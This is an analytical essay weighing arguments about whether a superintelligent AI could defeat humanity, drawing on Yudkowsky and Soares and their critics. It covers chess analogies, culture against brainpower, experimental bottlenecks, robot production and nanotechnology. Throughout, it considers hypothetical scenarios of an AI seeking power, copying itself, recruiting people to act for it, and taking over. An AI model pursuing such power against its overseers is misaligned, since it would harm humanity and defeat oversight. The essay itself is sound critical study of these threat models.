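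In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever in human brains explains this difference. They don't think a precise definition is necessary, since a forest fire can burn people who don't understand the chemistry of fire.

Soares adds, in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that the difference is one of kind, since chimpanzees don't write even bad scientific papers. He takes this as a sign that intelligence has thresholds, and that a small improvement in the right place can make an enormous difference. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, so he thinks nobody can be confident that AI is far from crossing one.

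But we know of only one jump like this. Perhaps the important step was being able to use language and build on other people's ideas, and no further step would make as much difference. The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can in principle understand anything that is understandable. On this view, an AI could still think faster than people and remember more, which might give it a large lead, but the gap wouldn't be like the one between chimpanzees and us. Soares is right that we can't rule out another threshold, but nobody has shown that one exists.

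### Brains or culture

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its earliest known members already had brains about as large as ours. Everyone lived by hunting and gathering for the first 96% of that time, until farming began about 12,000 years ago. Brains hardly grew while people passed on a growing stock of knowledge, so bigger brains can't explain the progress from stone axes to nuclear reactors.

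The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power mainly to this accumulated culture, and that individuals are helpless without it. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived partly on a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous without careful preparation. The explorers ate it without preparing it properly and starved. Henrich also cites an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children the same puzzles. The two groups did about equally well on puzzles about space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from a demonstration. (Children go on to get much better at the other puzzles too, so this doesn't show that adults are no better than chimpanzees at solving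 problems alone.)

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes the same point in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). In the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but he and the other castaways never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski thinks that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips again.

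Patel applies this to whole countries. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that people's IQ scores are only modestly correlated with their incomes, while national average scores are strongly correlated with how well countries do. (Rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which may partly explain their higher scores.) Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped make Britain powerful. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

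This is a good objection to the idea of a lone genius machine, but AI doesn't develop or work in isolation. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of our culture, and a company can run many copies of a model. One of Patel's commenters says that humans on the savannah are powerful in large groups but not very powerful alone, and that an AI that can copy itself and share its memories already amounts to a group. The commenter doesn't think Patel's picture should reassure anyone.

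Copying is also an answer to Cegłowski's argument that an AI would need a long childhood among people before it could do much. Companies now train models in months, and every copy starts with everything the original learned.

Ten thousand copies of one engineer are not as good as ten thousand different engineers, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Books also don't contain everything people know, such as how a technician can tell that a machine is about to fail. So AI can acquire much of the advantage that culture gives humans, and could add to it quickly, but we can't infer from this how far ahead of us it would get.

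Brains still matter on Henrich's account, because chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate culture and have accumulated very little. As Soares says, humanity also began with nothing and built its civilisation from there.

### Armies from different centuries

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky compares humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. Knights would lose to tanks and aircraft they couldn't have foreseen. He has also imagined sending the plans for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People who built it would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the physical law it relies on.

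A modern army would certainly defeat an eleventh-century one, but because of its technology, not because its soldiers are cleverer. People in the eleventh century were probably born with much the same abilities as we are. The comparison can't support the claim that intelligence brings superior technology, because it assumes that a superintelligence would have that technology. It does illustrate that people may be unable to imagine the weapon that defeats them.

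Battles between unequally armed forces have gone both ways. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian force with machine guns and artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost 48 men. But at Isandlwana in 1879, some 20,000 Zulus armed mostly with spears overran a British camp of about 1,800 men who had modern rifles and two field guns. Superior weapons don't guarantee victory when the other side has enough people and the technological lead is small. A lead of a thousand years would be different, but it is unclear how an AI would get that far ahead before anyone responded.

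A modern army needs factories. A soldier who travelled back to 1066 with a machine gun would soon run out of ammunition, and no blacksmith could make more. An AI with brilliant designs would be in a similar position until it got control of the industry needed to produce them.

### Predicting the winner at chess

People often ask how an AI would defeat humanity. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, since they would have to play as well as it does, but they can predict that it would beat them. When an interviewer asked Soares what the last weeks before a catastrophe would look like, he similarly said that anyone can predict that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat a six-year-old, but not what the board would look like just before the end.

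Someone who can't describe an AI's plan might still be right that it would win, just as we can expect Stockfish to beat a person at chess without predicting its moves. But our confidence in Stockfish comes from the many games that chess programs have won against people. No AI has taken over a civilisation, so the prediction that one would win has to rest on other evidence.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives other reasons to doubt the comparison with chess. Chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, whereas generals in a war don't know what the enemy has and usually have to change their plans after the first battle. Chess players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments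 and large companies.

Hidden information alone doesn't stop a program from beating people. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players without seeing their cards. But poker has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing millions of hands against itself, which isn't possible with wars.

Greater skill can make up for weaker forces, but only up to a point. Chess programs can beat many grandmasters in fast games even after giving up a knight at the start, but no player can checkmate with only a king. Whether an AI could overcome its disadvantage likewise depends on how large it is.

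The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to support both sides. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one. Yet AlphaZero became much stronger than any human with play that mostly agreed with human chess theory. If engineering is similar, a superintelligence might easily beat human engineers while using mostly familiar technology.

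An AI could be worse than people at some tasks and still beat them overall. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a drawn chess position that a program judged to be winning until someone went through the moves with it. The same program can easily beat any human player.

Understanding AI suggests that a person could avoid losing to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. Similarly, people threatened by one AI could ask others for help. The question would then be whether the best AI is much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. This is a strong point if several companies have similar systems and at least some of them are on our side. But the same review accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that nobody can design an AI to follow human instructions reliably. If that argument is right, people might not be able to trust the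 second-best AI's advice.

### Diminishing returns

Some critics, like Kevin Kelly above, argue that there is no single thing called intelligence for an AI to have more of. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replies that an AI could then surpass us at each mental ability separately, since humans didn't evolve to be as good as possible at any one task. This seems right, but some abilities may bring much less power than others.

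Other critics think the returns to intelligence diminish. They may mean that it gets harder to make an AI smarter, or that being smarter helps less and less. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad mostly argues that making an AI smarter gets harder. He gives the example of computer chips, where engineers kept doubling the number of transistors about every two years, but by the 2010s this took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar argument about science in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He also points out that most people with extremely high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary, and concludes that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do.

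Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will improve explosively, but it has less to do with what a superintelligence could accomplish if people built one slowly. Chollet compares people with each other, which can be misleading. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most because nearly all of them are tall, but height still helps in basketball.

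The same problem affects the argument that clever people don't run the world. Understanding AI notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining political power, while Roosevelt and Churchill, who were less gifted scientifically, stayed in charge. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. One of his commenters asks in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be necessary for power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Still, the example of Fermi and Turing shows that being the cleverest person on a project doesn't put you in charge of it, and that governments can use people who are cleverer than their leaders.

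Being smarter helps less and less at some tasks. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. Weather forecasting is another example. If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, the time errors take to double ten times (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real forecasts gain even less, because very small errors grow faster.

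Searching for the best plan can be just as hard. The blogger reggieraye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points to problems in which the number of possible solutions grows exponentially. If a plan consists of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ possible plans. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices if it had to check every plan in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, that many such problems have no shortcut that always works. These limits leave plenty of room for finding better plans, though. A delivery company, for example, needs only a good route for its vans, not the shortest possible one.

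The result of a contest depends on how far one side is ahead of the other. In chess, Elo ratings measure this lead. Counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, 400 gives 91%, and 700 gives 98%. The best programs are rated roughly 700 points above Carlsen, although the two ratings come from separate systems. Doubling that lead would hardly change the results, because the program would already win nearly all the points. So even if extra skill brings diminishing returns, the stronger side can still win overwhelmingly.

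### Hawking's cat

Cegłowski accepts more of the case for superintelligence than most people who ridicule it. He thinks a brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, and sees no reason to believe humans are near the limit of intelligence. His best-known objections are about intelligent agents who fail to get what they want.

Cegłowski gives the example of Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. However well Hawking understood the cat's mind, he couldn't make it go in if it didn't want to. Cegłowski says an AI on a server would be just as unable to use force and would have to persuade people to help it. Einstein could have tried to grab the cat, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped him do it, and he might have failed.

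Hawking could have asked a carer to do it, which is roughly how Soares and Larsen expect an AI to get around having no hands. People are also easier to influence than cats in some ways, because they understand language and want money. Hawking, for example, persuaded millions of people to buy a book about cosmology. Einstein's cat is a weak example too, because people take unwilling cats to the vet every day. They wear gloves, wrap the cat in a towel or sedate it, and they thought of these methods because they are smarter than cats.

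Cegłowski's third example is the Emu War of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus that were eating farmers' crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up. It's a good example of intelligent people's plans failing in practice. But the government then paid hunters a bounty for each bird they killed, and they claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. Europeans had also wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century, through hunting and perhaps fire.

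These stories show that a much smarter opponent can lose a particular encounter. An AI's first attempts to gain power might fail too, and people would learn from them, something emus mostly can't do. But the army could try again after it failed, and in the long run human decisions have affected emus far more than the reverse.

Cegłowski begins his talk by praising the physicists at Los Alamos, who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it wouldn't. An online reply objects that they did the calculation instead of making fun of the idea. Cegłowski could answer that they understood nuclear reactions well enough to do it, and that nobody understands minds that well. This is a good reason to be unsure about superintelligence, but it doesn't support his confidence that the danger is silly.

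### What "intelligence is not magic" can mean

Critics often say that intelligence is not magic. They may mean that it can't break the laws of physics, can't find large possibilities that everyone has missed, or can't do anything without hands.

Everyone in this debate agrees that advanced AI can't break the laws of physics. For this to be an objection, critics have to show that those laws rule out something the AI would need, or that human technology is already near the limit. The blogger reggieraye's exponential problems are real limits, but they don't show that our technology is close to them. In Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that limits on land, water and energy would prevent the planet from supporting ten per cent annual growth for long, but that doesn't show it either. Such limits matter for forecasts of enormous wealth,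 but an AI might need far fewer resources to become dangerous.

People disagree about whether a superintelligence could find large possibilities that humans have missed. Critics who expect strongly diminishing returns must hold that it couldn't, at least for technologies that would bring a great deal of power. History makes it hard to believe that humans have missed none at all. The law behind the air conditioner already held in the eleventh century, and the mould that makes penicillin existed long before Alexander Fleming noticed its effect. But AlphaZero's chess was mostly familiar, which shows that a much better mind won't necessarily overturn what people know. Understanding AI's reviewer expects AI to solve long-standing problems, but thinks living things and societies are too complex for anyone to master by thought alone, so progress has to wait for experiments.

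He finds a contradiction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which says that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail, and also that a superintelligence could design new forms of life. These claims are compatible. An engineer can build a reliable aircraft without predicting every swirl of air around it, by choosing a design that doesn't depend on those details. It's much less clear that anyone could design an organism this way.

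Hawking's cat, Wilks's telephone directory and Xing's doubts about biological weapons all depend on an AI being unable to act without hands. If this means only that software has no body, it's true but not very reassuring. The forum post *The AI industrial explosion part 5* observes that definitions of AGI describe its mental abilities because those are the core of the idea, and that this doesn't mean an AGI couldn't act in the physical world. It could work through people and connected machines.

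Hiring people to do physical work is only a partial answer, because the AI would still depend on them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker says that today's humanoid robots are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, which people judge with the help of many touch sensors in their hands. An AI could become very influential long before it could do without people. Until robots can run the mines, power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, killing everyone would leave no one to keep its computers running.

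## How much can be done by thinking and how much needs experiments

An AI with robots or people working for it would still have to find out whether its inventions worked. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and a biologist can't shorten it by thinking harder. If new technology needs a long series of trials, a superintelligence might wait nearly as long as human engineers do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the wait would be short, and their guess that a superintelligence could build nanotechnology depends on this.

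### How much a few observations can show

The boldest claim about how little data a great mind would need comes from *That Alien Message*, a short story that Yudkowsky published in May 2008. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, in a binary code. After about seven weeks people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of an alien world. A second picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. The first suggests how many dimensions the aliens' world has, the second shows things moving, and the third shows how their speeds change. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict what they will see.

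Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein extracted only a tiny part of the information in his data. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen the third frame of a video of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

At least three frames are needed to measure the apple's acceleration. If its heights in frames a time t apart are h₁, h₂ and h₃, its acceleration is (h₃ − 2h₂ + h₁)/t². Checking whether the acceleration stays the same takes a fourth frame. A clever observer could therefore use a handful of frames to work out roughly what Galileo knew about falling objects, but explaining why they fall is much harder.

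Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of data. On average, one new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could at best pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. This limit is no obstacle here, because a single uncompressed webcam frame contains millions of bits, far more than it takes to write down the laws of physics. But bits don't help if they repeat what earlier bits showed or are irrelevant to the question.

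A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that this is the problem with the apple. According to Newton, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, that force would move each apple little more than a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicately hung rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such an attraction in the laboratory.

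At the start of the post, titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and asks them how an AI could deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics. The software that made them included neither Einstein's theory of gravity nor Newton's, so an AI that deduced either theory would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, who said only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would think the theory likely. titotal even helps Yudkowsky's case by suggesting that the apple might seem to fall because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The similarity between gravity and acceleration led Einstein to general relativity, so a superintelligence might well think of the theory early. But an engineer needs to know which theory is true, and titotal is right that three frames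 can't show that.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse and found that the Sun bends light by about as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say careful thinkers didn't need to wait for this evidence, because Einstein's theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. They say the wait was eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. His first prediction of the bending, in 1911, was half the right value. He corrected it by improving his theory, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports their argument.

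But Einstein could do without a new experiment because astronomers had spent generations measuring Mercury's position. An AI would have much more existing data to work from. It could read the laws of physics in a textbook instead of having to deduce them from an apple, and titotal agrees that no real AI would be as short of data as the one in the example. A more useful question is whether an AI that knows the laws could predict how a new machine will behave.

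### From the laws of physics to a working machine

The Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, describes how electrons behave in atoms and materials. In principle it covers most of chemistry, but people can solve it exactly only for very simple systems, because each electron affects all the others.

If a computer represents space by K points along each of three dimensions, it has to consider K³ᴺ combinations of positions for N electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. With just ten points per dimension, that makes 10⁸⁴ combinations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a superintelligence couldn't store the answer in this form.

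Scientists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each region rather than every combination of their positions. In its standard form, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so if a calculation with 100 electrons takes a minute, one with 10,000 takes nearly two years. With a more accurate method whose work grows with the fourth power, the same increase in electrons would turn a minute into 190 years. The faster methods can also be badly wrong. They often predict only about half the true band gap, a property that determines, for example, the colour of an LED's light.

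A superintelligence might find much better approximations. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the Schrödinger equation, which saves biologists a great many experiments. But it learned to do this from about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had measured in experiments over half a century. Nobody knows how many other problems have a similar shortcut, or whether enough data exists to find it.

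In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes a more general obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. The only way to find out what some systems will do is to follow them step by step, so a better mind would have no quicker method. This limit is real but may not matter much to engineers. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) explains that many quantum systems produce results that ordinary computers can't reproduce, but that these results often look like featureless noise and differ each time. An engineer has little use for a machine like that and would choose one that behaves predictably.

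Even a perfect calculation describes an ideal material. A real piece of silicon contains impurities, and a theorist can't identify them without examining it. Somebody also has to order the parts, prepare the samples and keep the instruments working. When an experiment fails, they have to work out whether the theory was wrong, the instrument was faulty or a dirty beaker contaminated the sample.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people need fewer trials when trials are expensive. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix it later, but engineers can't do that with a space probe, so they put far more effort into getting it right beforehand. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, unfolded itself in space and worked the first time. But its builders had tested it on the ground for years. In 2018, when they blasted it with sound to imitate a launch, screws and washers came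 off the cover of its sunshield. Good planning let the engineers do their testing on the ground, but they still needed the tests to find faults like this one.

### The bottleneck formula

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours might not invent things a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster.

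The same calculation works for research. Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and k the number of times faster that an AI thinks. The experiments take as long as before, so the project takes (1 − p) + p/k of its original time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. The table compares such an AI with one that thinks ten times faster than people.

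| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thought is 10,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 909 |

If thinking takes up 90% of a project and experiments take up the other 10%, making thought 10,000 times faster instead of ten times faster doesn't double the overall speed. Whether experiments take up 10% of the time or 1% matters much more than that extra thinking speed.

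The share varies enormously. In pure mathematics, thinking is nearly everything. Vaccines are close to the opposite extreme. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it in December. An infinitely fast thinker would have saved two days on the design. The rest of the year went on manufacturing and trials, the largest of which had 30,000 volunteers. (The design was so quick because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and developing the method, and an AI might have shortened those years considerably.)

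The formula assumes that experiments take as long as before. If an AI could also make them m times faster, the speed-up would be 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k). With p = 0.9, k = 10,000 and m = 10, the speed-up is 99 instead of 10. Making experiments ten times faster has the same effect as raising the share of thinking from 90% to 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be good at speeding up experiments.

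### Fewer and faster experiments

Some people argue that a fast thinker would notice that it was waiting for experiments and would try to shorten the wait. It could look for the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quicker one, run many rough tests side by side, or build better equipment. It could also test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards.

Thinking beforehand can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a chemist has 100 possible catalysts and knows that exactly one of them works. Testing them one by one could take 99 tests. Instead, the chemist can number them from 1 to 100 in binary, which takes seven digits, and make seven mixtures. The first contains every catalyst whose first digit is 1, the second every catalyst whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that work are the ones containing the right catalyst, so the seven results give its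 number, and all seven tests can run at the same time. If several catalysts work, or if they interfere with each other, the results are much harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have plenty of time to think through experiments like this.

Running tests at the same time saves time only when they don't depend on each other. A thousand laboratories can try a thousand first guesses in a week. But if each new guess depends on the previous result, and it takes 50 week-long rounds to get the machine working, the project lasts 50 weeks however many laboratories there are. Counting the rounds may therefore be the best way to estimate how long a new technology would take, but nobody knows how many rounds a machine that has never been built would need.

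Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest skipping some tests by building a device that works whichever theory turns out to be right. Their example is GPS. In 1977 American engineers launched a test satellite whose clock could run with or without a correction for relativity. They left the correction off for about 20 days, saw that the clock gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and then turned the correction on. This was easy because there were only two possibilities. A machine with 50 uncertain parts, each of which might need one of two designs, has about a million billion possible versions, which is too many to allow for each one separately.

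Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which they say finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only about a 1.15-fold speed-up. The later fall in the cost of sequencing supports them better. Reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, because engineers had invented machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. This shows that people can make experiments vastly cheaper, but it took two decades. A superintelligence would presumably do it faster, though its new machines would need testing too.

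### The compressed century

Amodei tries to allow for both sides in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The AIs in his "country of geniuses" work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but he gives five reasons they couldn't do everything immediately. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some data doesn't exist yet, which is why even the cleverest particle physicists have to wait for new accelerators. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits hold technology back, as he thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, no AI could break the laws of physics.

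Amodei still expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic. Even so, a tenfold speedup is a very modest forecast for an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster. The formula gives a tenfold speedup if thinking takes up 90% of the time and experiments don't speed up at all.

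Amodei expects so much because he thinks that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that a small number of researchers make them, often several each. This suggests that such discoveries depend more on skill than on luck, so more skill would bring more of them. Lockwood, commenting on the essay, finds this argument powerful. But success also brings a researcher more money, better equipment and the best students, which makes another discovery more likely. If that explains much of the pattern, extra intelligence would help less than Amodei thinks.

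Amodei is even open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, and Lockwood agrees. These views are consistent if most of the delay comes at the beginning, even though both scenarios amount to at least 100 years of progress per year. Amodei thinks researchers have to go through a certain number of rounds of experiments to learn what they can't deduce, and the first few rounds could take the whole year. Once the AIs had those results and better equipment, they could work on a great many problems at once.

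He also thinks clinical trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. More effective drugs would therefore save a lot of time in recruiting patients, but they wouldn't shorten trials for slow diseases much. To show that a drug keeps people free of Alzheimer's for ten years, doctors have to wait ten years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts who will get it.

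### What AI has done in laboratories

The best recent evidence that AI can replace experiments comes from protein design. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery used its model Chai-2 to design antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 52 targets. It tested no more than 20 designs for each, in a single round that took about two weeks. About 16% of the designs stuck to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one design that worked. The company says this success rate is more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods. Researchers who used to make and test thousands of candidates may now need a few dozen. These are the company's own results, though, and an antibody that sticks to its target is still far from being a medicine.

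Automated laboratories try to speed up experiments. In a project that OpenAI reported in February 2026, its model GPT-5 chose recipes for making a fluorescent protein without living cells, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The model used each set of results to choose the next recipes. In six rounds it tried more than 36,000 recipes and found one that cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. The robots tested far more recipes per round than a person could, but the model still had to wait for each round's results. The cost reduction is useful, but improving a known process is much easier than inventing a new kind of machine.

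Interpreting the results can also be difficult. In 2023, researchers at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Chemists who re-examined the data the following year concluded that it hadn't made any. They said that the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and that many of the materials were probably known ones with their atoms arranged less regularly.

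It can also be hard to tell how much of a discovery came from an AI's thinking and how much from other people's experiments. Suppose biologists spend years measuring an enzyme and then share their results with an AI, which works out what the enzyme does. The AI may have saved them months at the end, but the discovery still took years of laboratory work.

### How fast robots could multiply

An AI could run more experiments at once if it had more laboratories, and it could get them sooner if robots built them. Some researchers think physical production would then grow extraordinarily fast. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss this "industrial explosion" in three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories build more robots and factories, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They consider the case for an economy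 that doubles every week, and how natural resources might limit growth. The last phase requires something like molecular nanotechnology, so it would be circular to use that phase's growth rates to argue that an AI could develop nanotechnology.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more cautious calculation that assumes no new technology. It uses government tables that show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. Today it makes little sense to build factories much faster than the workforce grows, because nobody could staff them. If robots could do all the work, the economy could put its output into more machines, and Binder finds that production would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

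That rate applies to an economy that robots already run. Binder expects the first doubling from today's economy to take several years. Electricity generation, for example, would double in about four years and again in another two.

He also considers whether jobs that robots can't do would stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had been doing the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is the bottleneck formula with p = 0.95 and a very large k. The 20-fold figure assumes people can learn the remaining task. If training for it took ten years, production would run short of workers much sooner.

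Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. The world currently makes enough of certain precision gears for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would take a long time to replace them. But these figures assume that human managers run the expansion and that robots don't yet help much to build more robots.

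Companies also take time to adopt a new technology. Binder says that a delay of a few years hardly matters, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years could matter a great deal to whether people would have time to respond to a dangerous AI. Binder himself points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

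A faster-growing economy would let an AI run more experiments, but it wouldn't reduce the number of rounds of experiments it takes to invent something. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wants people to estimate how much sooner a particular technology, such as nanotechnology, would arrive if many AIs worked on it. It knows of only one public attempt at anything similar, in which Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and found that it could double in size within weeks. Engineers already know how to make solar panels, so Binder didn't have to guess how many experiments it would take to invent them.

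## Molecular nanotechnology: the theoretical case and its critics

Scientists disagree about whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology, so it is hard to estimate how soon AIs could invent it. Its supporters have mostly relied on calculations, and its critics have mostly argued that the calculations leave out the hard part.

### Writing on the head of a pin

Richard Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the published text of his 1959 lecture, began with the idea of fitting the 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, which would require shrinking the text 25,000 times. The smallest dot that the eye can see on a page would then be 32 atoms across and cover about 1,000 atoms, enough to form a dot. Nobody had a standard way to write so small, but Feynman suggested running an electron microscope in reverse. In 1985 Tom Newman, a graduate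 student at Stanford, used an electron beam to write a page of Dickens at that scale and won a $1,000 prize that Feynman had offered.

Feynman also imagined that within ten years one library card could hold the 120,000 volumes in Caltech's library. By his figures, a volume takes about 42 million bits, so the whole library takes about 5 trillion. The two-terabyte memory card described earlier holds more than three times as much and is smaller than a library card. He was right that the books would fit, but he expected it decades too early. He also wanted computer wires 10 to 100 atoms across, and the gates of the most advanced transistors are now in that range.

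Feynman was careful to say that he was describing what the laws of physics allow, not how to do it. Miniature books and wires don't have to do any chemistry, but he also asked whether there might be a physical way to make any chemical substance, and left others to work out a method.

### Drexler's method

Drexler tried to do so in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He looked for designs that he could analyse with confidence, even if an engineer planning to build something could probably find better ones. He used cautious figures and left wide margins. He reasoned that if a clumsy design works on paper, the real technology should be able to do at least as well. Yudkowsky later used the same kind of lower-bound argument.

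The method explains why Drexler's machines look so unlike cells. He chose stiff, diamond-like ("diamondoid") materials partly because their shape follows from their bonds, whereas in 1992 nobody could reliably predict how a new protein would fold.

Stiffness also helps with heat. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate*, from the organisation that Drexler co-founded, answers the chemist Martin Moskovits, who objected that a nanobot's limbs would jitter too much to place anything accurately. The size of the jitter depends on the temperature and on how stiff the arm is:

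σ = √(k_B T / k)

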